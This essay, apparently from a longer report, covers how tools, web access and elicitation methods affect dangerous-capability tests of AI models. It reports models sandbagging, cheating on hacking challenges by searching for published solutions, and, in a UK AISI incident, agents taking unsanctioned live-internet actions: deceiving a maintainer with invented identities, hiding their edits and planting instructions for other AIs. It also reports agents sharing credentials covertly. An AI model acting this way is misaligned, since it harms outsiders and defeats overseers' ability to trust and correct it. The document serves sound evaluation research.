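The effect of using a tool is often more relevant to danger than the effect of having access to it, because an attacker can tell a model to use a tool it has ignored. If a model rarely called a useful tool, the tester should repeat the test with an instruction to use it and publish both results.

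An evaluation that compares results with and without tools should use the same tasks, number of attempts and reasoning budget in both conditions. The report should also state how many tasks the model answered in each condition and how often it called each tool.

If a tester can run only two conditions, the model without tools is probably the one to leave out, even though it seems closest to measuring the model's own capability. The model's score with tools shows what an attacker could achieve, and a weak model's score with the same tools shows how much of that an attacker could still achieve without the tested model.

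## What a failed attempt shows about danger

Suppose a model fails every task in a dangerous-capability test, even with a good scaffold, code execution and many attempts. Its developer would like to conclude that the model lacks the ability being tested. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) says that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, often depend on this inference. Whether the conclusion is justified depends on how often a model with the ability would fail the same test.

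Call that the miss rate, *m*, and let *p* be the chance, judged before the test, that the model has the ability. If a model without the ability always fails, the chance that a model has it despite failing is

*p* × *m* ÷ (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 30%. If the model takes the test without assistance and 60% of capable models would fail that way, a failure lowers the chance that the model is capable only to about 20%. If generous assistance cuts that failure rate to 10%, a failure lowers the chance to about 4%. That is still above the 1% limit that follows if a missed danger does 99 times as much harm as a needless restriction. For a failure alone to bring the chance below 1%, fewer than about 2.4% of capable models would have to fail the test.

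Repeated attempts reduce the chance that a tester misses a capability because of bad luck. If a model fails *n* independent attempts at a task, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate in that setup is below roughly 3 ÷ *n*. That limit is about 6% after 50 failures and 1% after 300. Even a 1% success rate could matter, because a thousand attackers who each tried once would succeed about ten times. More attempts with the same tools also can't show what the model would do with better ones, or whether it was holding back.

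### Bounding people and bounding the model

Testers usually read a score as a lower bound on what a model can do. To say that a model can't do something, they need an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two ways to get one.

Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what people could get from a model by prompting it, building scaffolds for it or training it further. The developer hires a red team to play the attackers and try to cause a given harm in a test. If the red team is at least as capable as the real attackers and still fails, the attackers should fail too.

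Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on the harm a model might do if something in real use triggers behaviour that never appeared in testing. For example, a model that writes a company's software might insert hidden flaws only when it is working on the company's real code. To find the bound, the developer replaces the model with a version that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could, and measures how much harm that version does.

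A developer can check the assumptions behind human-bounding fairly easily by comparing the red team's labour and skill with the attackers'. In Redwood Research's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The red team can't outdo everyone who builds and publishes AI tools, but it can use whatever they publish, just as the terrorists can.

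That last point holds only while the red team is still working, since a team that finished in March can't use a scaffold published in June. Redwood Research therefore applies the argument only to a fixed situation, and recommends repeating the test as scaffolds and training methods improve. Repeating the test works if the model stays on the developer's secure servers, where the developer can still respond to a bad result.

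Generalization-bounding requires assuming either that the model is unlikely to underperform deliberately or that further training has removed the tendency. A test for misuse often needs both kinds of bound, since a red team may fail only because the model withheld an ability from it. Attackers gain nothing from that ability if the model would withhold it from them too. The danger is that the model holds back when it recognises a test but performs normally for a criminal whose request looks like ordinary work.

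### Whether evaluators can outdo attackers

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluators can rule out misuse only if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses of the model and find every one that attackers could exploit. If even these evaluators can't cause harm with the model, it is reasonable to assume that the attackers can't either.

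Each side has advantages, and most of them can disappear:

| Advantage | Who has it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| A version of the model that doesn't refuse | Evaluators | Stolen or published weights, or a reliable jailbreak |
| Training the model for the dangerous task | Evaluators | Stolen or published weights |
| Unreleased tools and helper models | Evaluators inside the company | Release or theft |
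| Many people trying different ideas | Attackers | Limits on who may use the model |
| Months or years to keep trying | Attackers | Withdrawal of the model |
| Tools invented after the test | Attackers | A new test with the same tools |
| Secret software and expertise | States | Little that evaluators control |

Evaluators who use a model without safeguards have a large advantage over amateurs, who might spend weeks getting around refusals while the evaluators work on the task itself. But outside evaluators often don't get this version of the model, and without it they may have no advantage over a customer. The advantage also depends on keeping the weights secure, because anyone who obtains them through publication or theft can remove the refusals and train the model for the task. Barnett and Thiergart argue that preventing theft of the weights becomes critical once a safety case relies on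 access that only evaluators have.

The number of attackers matters most when success depends on one unusual idea. Ten testers might try a hundred approaches in a month, while thousands of users try far more in a year. The number matters less when every approach runs into the same obstacle, such as a calculation the model always gets wrong. Testers can therefore learn a lot from the transcripts of failed runs. A hundred runs that stopped at the same hard step are better evidence that the model can't do the task than a hundred that each went wrong in a different, easily fixed way.

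Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match states, whose abilities are secret. They add that a state may have little reason to spend money on a model that is no better than its own experts. It has more reason if the model surpasses human experts or makes attacks cheap enough to run on a large scale.

They considered it extremely likely that evaluators in 2024 were overlooking important dangers or failing to bring out models' abilities. One of their examples is CyberSecEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it had several attempts, so the original 5% was far below the limit of what the model could do.

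The example proves that a model can score low despite having a large ability, but not that this is still common. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and scaffolds of similar quality now make less difference to leading models, at least in software work. Barnett and Thiergart thought future models might need scaffolds less, though they called this very uncertain.

Barnett and Thiergart also conclude that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a model's abilities, because no principled method shows that testers have brought out everything it can do. Their disagreement with Redwood Research is narrower than this suggests, because they accept that a misuse test only has to cover what humans can get from a model, not its full potential. Their objection applies fully to a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester found.

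A failed attempt can justify a limited claim, such as "amateurs can't use this model, on the company's servers, to carry out this attack with the tools available in December 2026". It does so only if the evaluators had better access than the amateurs, all the tools that amateurs could obtain, and enough time to fix the obvious faults. The same failure supports a much weaker claim about states, and hardly any claim about what people will be able to do in five years with published weights.

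### Models that withhold an ability

Redwood Research lists several reasons models can perform below their ability: sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), an aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating humans even where another method would work better. Training a model to be helpful on all kinds of requests probably removes a general aversion to harm, because the aversion appears throughout that training. But a model that sandbagged only on a few strategically important tasks might rarely do so during that training, so the training would leave the behaviour in place.

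To estimate how often their methods miss a hidden ability, testers can build models that have one. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) did this with password-locked models, the kind METR suggested for checking its own procedure. The password restored normal performance, so the researchers could check how much of the hidden ability a tester would recover without the password.

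They used two kinds of locked model. The standard kind had learned to give poor answers when the password was missing. To make the second kind harder to unlock, they adapted circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal activity a model relies on for a task. They then tried three families of techniques: changing the prompt, for instance by adding worked examples; activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs; and fine-tuning, which changes its weights.

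On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. Combining techniques generally helped. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access it requires.

The results on the two tasks may differ because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, while a program needs many correct steps in a row. A prompt that only partly undoes the lock may therefore be enough to answer the question but not to write the program. If so, the coding result is more relevant to tests in which a model must carry out a long attack. A tester who checked a prompting method only on multiple-choice questions would be too confident in it.

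A better scaffold does little to solve this problem because it mainly supplies what a model lacks, such as access to files, a memory or a way to run code. A model that is holding back already has the ability, and it can still hold back when given these tools. Extra attempts don't help much either. The 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes independent attempts, but if a model fails on purpose whenever it recognises the task, the tester learns little more from 300 failures than from one. A scaffold may still help by accident, for example if its prompts contain worked examples or make the test look like ordinary work.

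Redwood Research sets out a chain of conditions for fine-tuning to counter sandbagging. A model that would sandbag on the test must also sandbag on the training tasks. The training must then penalise it for doing so and change its behaviour.

Any of these can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one task, and that task is in the test set, the training never addresses the sandbagging. If the developer trains the model to copy human demonstrations, the training can't bring out abilities beyond the demonstrators', and it may teach the model a worse method. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so an agent trained to work like the humans might do worse.

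Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite error by teaching a model something it didn't know. A higher score after training then doesn't show that the original model was hiding anything. For a test of misuse, this matters only if attackers couldn't do the same training. A developer can reduce the risk by using few examples and making the training tasks less like the test tasks, but then a model that sandbags only on the test tasks is more likely to escape detection.

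Redwood Research regards experiments with locked models as the strongest evidence that a method works, but notes two limits. Researchers deliberately built these models to underperform, and a model that learned to underperform on its own might respond differently. The experiments also cover only abilities that somebody already knows how to bring out, because the tester needs a true score for comparison.

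Redwood Research's post expressed doubt that existing models at the time were capable of targeted sandbagging. Testers could support that view by checking that a model can't think of ways to sandbag, that its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and that it doesn't fail easy tasks while solving harder ones. If a model sandbagged on only a few tasks, the gap in its performance would look odd, and if it sandbagged on many, developers would notice and train it to do better.

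*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research tasks. The essay argues that such behaviour isn't yet coherent enough to count as scheming, and that the models' stated motives are often benevolent. Testers don't need to know the motive, because a model that hides a dangerous skill gets a misleadingly low score whether it does so to protect the public or for selfish reasons. The case concerns safety research, so it doesn't show that models sandbag on tests of hacking or biology, but as of late 2026 testers can no longer dismiss that possibility by assuming models are incapable of it.

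### Safety margins

A test doesn't have to bring out all of a model's ability if the company acts at a score below the level it considers dangerous. The gap between those two scores is a safety margin. Barnett and Thiergart note that the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's framework explicitly discussed such a margin.

A simple version looks like this:

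alarm level = danger level − (gain from future tools + ability the test missed + sampling error)

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of attack tasks. It repeats its tests every six months and needs two months to add safeguards, so it should act at a score far enough below 50% to allow for eight months of new tools. If new tools have been raising the scores of unchanged models by up to 2 points a month, that allowance is 16 points. The company adds 6 points for ability its methods may have missed and 8 for sampling error. The total margin is 30 points, so the company should act when a model scores 20%. If it tested every three months, the allowance for new tools would shrink to 10 points, and the score at which it should act would rise to 26%.

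Each allowance needs its own evidence. For future tools, testers can track how fast the scores of several older models rise as new scaffolds appear. For missed ability, they can ask another team to try to beat their score, or measure how much ability their methods fail to recover in locked models. The allowance for sampling error depends on the number of tasks and attempts. Adding the three allowances together is cautious, since all three worst cases are unlikely to occur at once.

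There is little published evidence on how large these allowances should be. Estimates that better elicitation improves performance as much as five to twenty times the training compute give a sense of scale, but they can't be converted directly into points on a hacking test. The Princeton study of attackers with a small budget is a more direct measurement, but it covers only one older model.

Sudden jumps are a bigger problem than slow growth. Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 66 points, from a starting score of 5%, in a single attempt. If the danger level had been 50%, a safety margin based on steady growth of a few points a month would not have triggered an alarm at 5%. Such jumps can happen when a model has most of the necessary skills but fails every time because one piece is missing.

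Testers can prepare for this by supplying the missing piece themselves, as in the tests of intrinsic capability. If giving a model decrypted code makes it succeed much more often, a new decryption tool could have the same effect, and the company should plan for it. This method covers only tools whose effect someone can imagine, but testers don't have to guess when those tools will appear.

Evaluators can also watch for an easier precursor skill that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or that both may appear together. A better scaffold could cause either result, since one improvement in memory or error recovery might help with both easy and hard tasks.

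If a model's weights are published, any finite safety margin is hard to defend, because it would have to cover every tool anyone will ever build for that model.

### Low risk on inadequate evidence

A safety assessment can depend heavily on a claim that a model can't do something. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the company's own models. One danger it covers is that a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions. Its central claim about this danger is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence that Anthropic would detect.

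Several other claims depend on this one. Anthropic has seen no severe misbehaviour, which is good evidence that there was none if a model couldn't misbehave unnoticed, but very weak evidence if it could. Anthropic acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company also raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

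METR published a review of this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

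These positions are compatible because, in the formula for a failed test, the reviewers started with a low *p* based on what they knew about the models' capabilities, but suspected a high *m*. Anthropic's reassuring results therefore hardly changed their estimate. The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but according to Jurkovic and colleagues, it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

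In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict about a different danger, that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model might automate research and development. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It was reassured instead by its own evaluations and by the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field.

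METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of experience after release, although it found some of the supporting arguments weak. Weeks of public use without a major incident are useful evidence, because many more people have tried the model than any red team could include. But this evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and it covers only harm that somebody would have noticed.

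By November, METR was less reassuring about research and development, this time with extensive access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Later that month, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. An argument that relies on models being too weak to cause a catastrophe gets less secure with each stronger model, and testers will find it harder to tell when it no longer holds.

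## Whether to allow internet access

Live internet access is the most consequential help a tester can allow. A model without it may fail at something an attacker could easily do. But access may also let the model find the answers online, and the model can then affect people who have nothing to do with the test.

Attackers have internet access, and they use it for more than looking up facts. A hacking agent often has to download a program that its container lacks, read the manual, or look up a software flaw published after the model's training ended. A tester can provide some of this material in a fixed set of documents, but the set will contain only what the tester thought to include. It may also help too much, since a model given twenty relevant documents doesn't have to work out which documents are relevant.

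Searching the web can raise scores a lot. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent built to answer questions by searching the web, on six sets of medical questions. With search switched on, its accuracy rose from 72.5% to 87.3% on MedMCQA and from 28.5% to 40.6% on the harder MedXpertQA. It gained only 2.3 points on MedQA, where it already scored 89.0% without search. Some of these gains came from the agent finding the test answers online.

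### Answers found online

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) described how a search agent can find a test question online together with its answer, and copy the answer. The researchers found that agents had located the correct answers to about 3% of the questions in three widely used benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell, by about 15% according to CAISI. A fall of that size on 3% of the questions changes the overall score by less than half a percentage point.

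Blocking one site does not solve the problem, because people also copy exam questions to forums, question banks and revision sites. Wang and colleagues found that the agent could retrieve answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions. They estimate that such leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, depending on the benchmark. For MedMCQA, the agent was right 97.5% of the time when it found a leaked answer, and 84.4% when its search turned up benchmark-related sites but no leaked question or answer. If the leaked questions were otherwise no easier, the leaks account for about 3 of the 15 points the agent gained from searching. Most of the gain therefore seems genuine, and cutting off the web would remove it along with the leaked answers.

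Leaks can matter much more in hacking tests. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models a search tool and 23 capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench, whose solutions are public. With no instructions about cheating, the models recovered the flag in 210 runs. They cheated in 78 of these, usually by searching the web for a published solution. The average success rate was 41.5% when these 78 runs counted as successes and 26.1% when they counted as failures.

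CAISI's earlier search of its own Cybench logs found successful cheating in only 0.3% of them. CAISI counted only successes that came from an online solution, and it calls the figure a lower bound. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted a success as cheated if the model had searched for the name of the challenge or competition, even if the search didn't supply the answer. Their 78 runs therefore probably include some in which the model solved the challenge itself.

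Without blocking any sites, the researchers repeated the test with a short instruction to solve each challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution. Successes without cheating rose from 26.1% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 had recovered 19 flags in the first test, 8 of them without cheating. With the instruction, it recovered 20, all without cheating. Each model attempted each challenge only once per condition, but chance is unlikely to explain the increase from 8 to 20.

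Discarding the runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 cheated would have understated what it could do honestly by more than half, a serious error in a test of how dangerous a model is. Testers who find that a model has looked up an answer should therefore rerun the task without giving the model access to it.

Instructions alone do not stop models from cheating. With a sterner warning that cheating meant automatic failure, successes achieved by cheating fell to 11, but eight models still had at least one. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which models searched the test's own software for the flag rose from 15 to 20.

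A model can search for useful information without cheating. Real targets often run software with known flaws, and security researchers publish descriptions of those flaws, sometimes with working attack code. An attacker would read them, so a hacking test should usually let the model read them too. Kouremetis and colleagues similarly allowed searches for general techniques and documentation.

### Recognising the test

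A model with web access may also discover that it is being tested, for example by searching for a phrase from the task and finding the competition's website. It might then deliberately underperform, or behave better than it would outside the test.

Isolation doesn't reliably prevent an AI from recognizing that it is being evaluated. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to separate it from other systems. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. According to UK AISI, the agent also worked out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. A missing internet connection can also be a clue, since few real hackers work without one. The risk of recognition is therefore a much weaker reason for cutting off the web than the risk of leaked answers.

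### A test that reached real people

On 21 July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

A week later, the institute discovered something more serious. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff had been comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for hacking exercises. They ran seven models 122 times in total, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. They chose these settings to show the most the models could do, in line with the institute's general approach to elicitation.

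In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent people harmful files and deceptive messages, and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems.

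The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. It acknowledged that some actions had limited effects and that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented worse ones. Its security team noticed the activity on 28 July because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within about an hour.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one connected series, so these counts don't give stable rates of misbehaviour. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and materials.

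Internet access can make test results less valid. Testers usually treat separate runs as independent attempts, but an agent that can post online can help the next one. A success may then depend on work from an earlier run, even if nobody has published a solution to the task.

### Causes and changes

UK AISI attributed the agents' overstepping partly to their persistence and the difficulty of the task. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. The prompt explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

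The other causes were in how the institute ran the test. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and nobody had told the agents not to manipulate people into giving access or approval (social engineering).

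Afterwards, the institute decided that internet access must be "actively justified rather than a default". It already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and said it would add them to its cyber ranges. It also promised real-time monitoring and extra checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October, UK AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and finished a first phase of security work with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. It could then resume most of its evaluations.

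Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes related failures at other organisations. Meta accidentally gave a model internet access during a test, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, distinguished such accidents from UK AISI's deliberate choice, but saw a lack of monitoring as the common failure. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, called UK AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

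Their comments suggest that monitored access could be acceptable. But monitoring helps only if it can stop an action in time, and an agent can send a malicious message in less than a second. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises testers to rehearse emergency shutdowns and give agents short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

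The people at risk from a test with live internet access have not agreed to take part. A company testing its own model can accept a risk to its own computers, but not on behalf of a volunteer who maintains free software. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the tester who wants live access, as UK AISI now does.

### Alternatives to the live web

A tester who needs some of what the internet provides can often supply it in a safer form.

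| Option | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted list of sites | Current documentation and code from chosen sources | Anything useful on sites the tester didn't foresee |
| Approved software mirror | The ability to install tools | General searching and reading |
| Frozen web copy | Searching and reading, under the same conditions in every run | Recent pages, logins and interactive services |
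| Simulated services | The chance to act on accounts, websites and invented people | Some realism |

A restricted list of sites is the easiest to set up, but the most useful sites can also be the riskiest. GitHub, where programmers share code, hosts many of the tools a hacking agent needs. But it can also host solutions to old challenges, and UK AISI's agent tried to plant malicious code there. The tester can reduce the danger by letting agents read pages but not log in or post. An agent can still send information out by hiding it in the address of a page it requests.

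An approved mirror is the tester's own copy of a software library, from which models can install packages without reaching the public internet. It suits tests in which the model mainly needs tools, but it can still leak answers. In coding tests that asked models to fix an old bug, CAISI found that some models had installed a newer version of the software to see the solution. The tester should freeze the mirror at a date before the fix.

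The tester should also make the mirror read-only for the agents. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's agents used the company's internal package manager as a message board to share exploits and credentials over several weeks. When OpenAI deleted the board and revoked the credentials, the agents recreated it another way.

A frozen web copy stores a large set of pages and lets the model search them. It tests much more of the model's skill at finding information than a small document store does, and two models tested months apart will see the same pages. If the tester makes the copy before anyone publishes a challenge, it can't contain a walkthrough of that challenge. But it will also lack any attack tool or report of a flaw published since then, so it may need regular updates, and each update makes new scores less comparable with old ones.

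Simulated services are the safest way to test what an agent does to other people. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government testers from several countries tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using tools that only imitated real actions. The testers accepted some loss of realism to avoid unexpected effects on the real world. Earlier tests had used a language model to generate the tools' responses, but these varied from run to run, so the testers wrote the responses by hand.

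Testers can also keep the tasks off the web. CAISI suggests sharing solutions only on request, so that models are less likely to find them. Keeping tasks unpublished removes most of the risk of leaked answers, even when the model has live internet access, but it doesn't protect outsiders. UK AISI's incident would have been just as serious with a new challenge.

### Does an offline test understate the danger?

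The main objection to all these restrictions is that attackers won't follow them. The objection is partly right, because a model's failure offline is weak evidence about what it could do online. The medical results show that the difference between offline and online performance can be large, although they come from question-answering and may not apply to hacking.

The objection matters little when the offline score is already high enough to require action, because testing with live access could only confirm the result. It therefore makes sense to test offline first and consider internet access only if the offline score doesn't settle the decision.

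Much of the internet's value to an attacker comes from reading and downloading, which frozen copies and mirrors can largely supply. To estimate what they leave out, the tester can run a few unpublished tasks with the frozen copy and again with the live web, monitoring the live runs closely and preventing the model from posting. If the model solves 50% of the tasks with the frozen copy and 56% with the live web, the tester could add 6 percentage points to the safety margin, though an estimate from so few tasks would be rough.

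The ability to act on real people is harder to replace. With live access, UK AISI's agents showed a willingness to deceive strangers, which is important evidence that a closed test with no people in it could not have produced. But the institute has since studied similar behaviour without exposing anyone. In September, it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Simulation has real drawbacks, because a model might act differently if it recognises the simulation, and invented maintainers may be easier or harder to fool than real ones. But testers can work on making simulations more convincing without putting strangers at risk.

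## Choosing the assistance for a particular evaluation

Disputes about assistance are easier to resolve once the tester has said what the test is for. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established standard, though several of its steps come from published guidance. The tester states the claim and the decision it will inform, lists the skills the task requires, asks four questions about each form of assistance, and only then builds the toolchain.

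### The claim and the decision

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to settle a test's purpose before running anything, because every later choice depends on it. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute, INESIA, wants evaluators to establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. For example, if a company will apply its strictest safeguards whatever the score, the choice of scaffold hardly matters.

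INESIA also recommends starting with light tests and going deeper if they show a signal. This saves money, but it needs an exception for dangerous capabilities. If a model succeeds in a light test, the tester can often stop there. If it fails, it may have had too little help, so the failure is not a reason to stop.

A useful claim names the model, the person using it, the assistance and the task. For example, "A criminal group with $20,000 and a public coding scaffold could use this model to reach a hospital's patient records" names all four, and it already rules out some toolchains. "This model is dangerous at hacking" names the model but leaves out the other three. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives a similar example, in which a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to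 make a dangerous pathogen.

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish claims about a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from claims about a construct. The share of attempts that reach the records in a replica network is a criterion, and hacking skill is a construct. Claims about constructs need more evidence, so a tester should avoid them when a claim about a criterion would inform the decision equally well.

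The decision an evaluation informs also determines how far to standardise the assistance. The international network says that evaluators should always score every model's output in the same way, but that they need to produce the output under uniform conditions only if the purpose requires it. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agree that the objective decides whether to test best-case performance or performance in expected use. A company can therefore give two models the same tools when choosing between them, and then give one of them everything an attacker could obtain when screening that model for danger.

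McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they set those scores before running the test. In one of their invented examples, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level ability, because human novices score 60%. Such a threshold applies only to models using the tools the tester had in mind when setting it. If those tools included scientific databases, a score of 40% without them does not rule out expert-level ability.

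### Target and access skills

For each skill the task requires, the tester can ask whether the result would still support the claim if something else supplied that skill. A model that uses a calculator to convert units may still know chemistry, so unit conversion is an access skill. If a document supplies the reaction, the result no longer supports the claim that the model knows it, so knowing the reaction is a target skill.

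Testers should write this list before they see any results, because afterwards every failure can look like a missing access skill. Experts will sometimes disagree about whether a skill is part of the ability being tested, as they did about decoding and reading comprehension. Testers can then run the test with and without help for the disputed skill and publish both scores, which is much easier with a model than with a child. The international network similarly recommends measuring the components of an ability separately where possible.

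### Four questions about each form of assistance

- Does it supply a target skill?
- Could the relevant actor obtain it?
- Can the tester measure its effect separately?
- What risk does it add?

A tool's name is a poor guide to whether it supplies a target skill. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines a benchmark in which agents fetch records from data sources. The benchmark's scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates, paged through the results until it had all the records, and submitted them. Together, these routine-sounding steps left the language model only a few blanks to fill in. Two leading agents scored 97.5, and a fixed set of rules with no language model scored 96.8.

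A separate fault was that the benchmark's automatic judge gave an invented set of records 0.987, the same score as the correct set. A tester should therefore run a few deliberately wrong answers through the scorer before comparing toolchains, since comparisons mean little if failures can score as well as successes.

Whether an actor could obtain a tool depends on whether it is public, how much it costs, and how much skill it takes to run. To measure the tool's effect, the tester needs scores for the model alone, the tools alone, the model with the tools, and a reference model with the same tools. The risks include harm to outsiders and leaked answers.

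If the assistance supplies a skill the evaluation is meant to measure, the tester removes the assistance or rewrites the claim to include it. The tester also removes assistance that the actor in the claim could not obtain. If nobody can measure the assistance's effect separately, it can stay, but the result then supports a claim only about the AI and the assistance together. If the assistance is too risky, the tester looks for a safer substitute, such as a frozen copy of the web, and reports what the substitute leaves out.

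### Two claims tested with the same tools

Suppose a developer has removed texts about dangerous viruses from a model's training data and wants to know whether the removal worked. The claim to be tested is that the model itself cannot solve laboratory problems involving these viruses. The target skills are recalling the relevant facts, judging which of them apply and spotting mistakes in a procedure. The access skills are understanding the question, doing the arithmetic and answering in the required format.

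Another developer wants to know whether an agent can break into a company's network unaided, because the developer's rules require stronger safeguards if it can. "Unaided" here means without human guidance, so the agent can still use software. The target skills are finding a weakness, choosing each step, recovering from errors and recognising success. The access skills include sending commands in the right format and reading their output.

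| Assistance | Claim about the model's own knowledge | Claim about an agent's unaided attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Accommodation if it only gives the model room to reason and fixes the answer format | Accommodation, unless it contains hints about this network |
| Retrieval | Modification | Accommodation for manuals and published flaws, modification for walkthroughs |
| Code execution | Accommodation for arithmetic, if the container holds no reference material | Accommodation |
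| Helper model | Modification, unless it is a copy of the tested model | Accommodation if attackers could obtain it and the claim names it |

**Retrieval** shows the contrast most clearly. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, the model has live access to three scientific databases. That suits a test of what novices could do with a model, because novices can search databases too. In the test of the data removal, it would restore the model's access to information the developer had removed. An agent attacking a network may need the manual for unfamiliar software, and providing it is consistent with the claim that the agent can complete the attack, since that claim doesn't require it to remember the manual.

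Suppose the model answered 75% of the virus questions before the removal, and afterwards it answers 35% without retrieval and 80% with it. The drop to 35% suggests that the removal worked, but the 80% suggests that it offers little protection against anyone with a search tool. A company that published only the 35% figure would make the model look safer than it is, and publishing only the 80% figure would make the removal look like a technical failure.

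Even the 35% may be too low an estimate of what the model knows. McCaslin and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to recover knowledge that a developer has tried to remove, and their example report describes three techniques for doing so. If the tester uses fine-tuning for this, it may teach the model the material again. To check, the tester could give the same fine-tuning to a similar model that never saw the material. If both models improve equally, the fine-tuning probably taught the material rather than recovering it.

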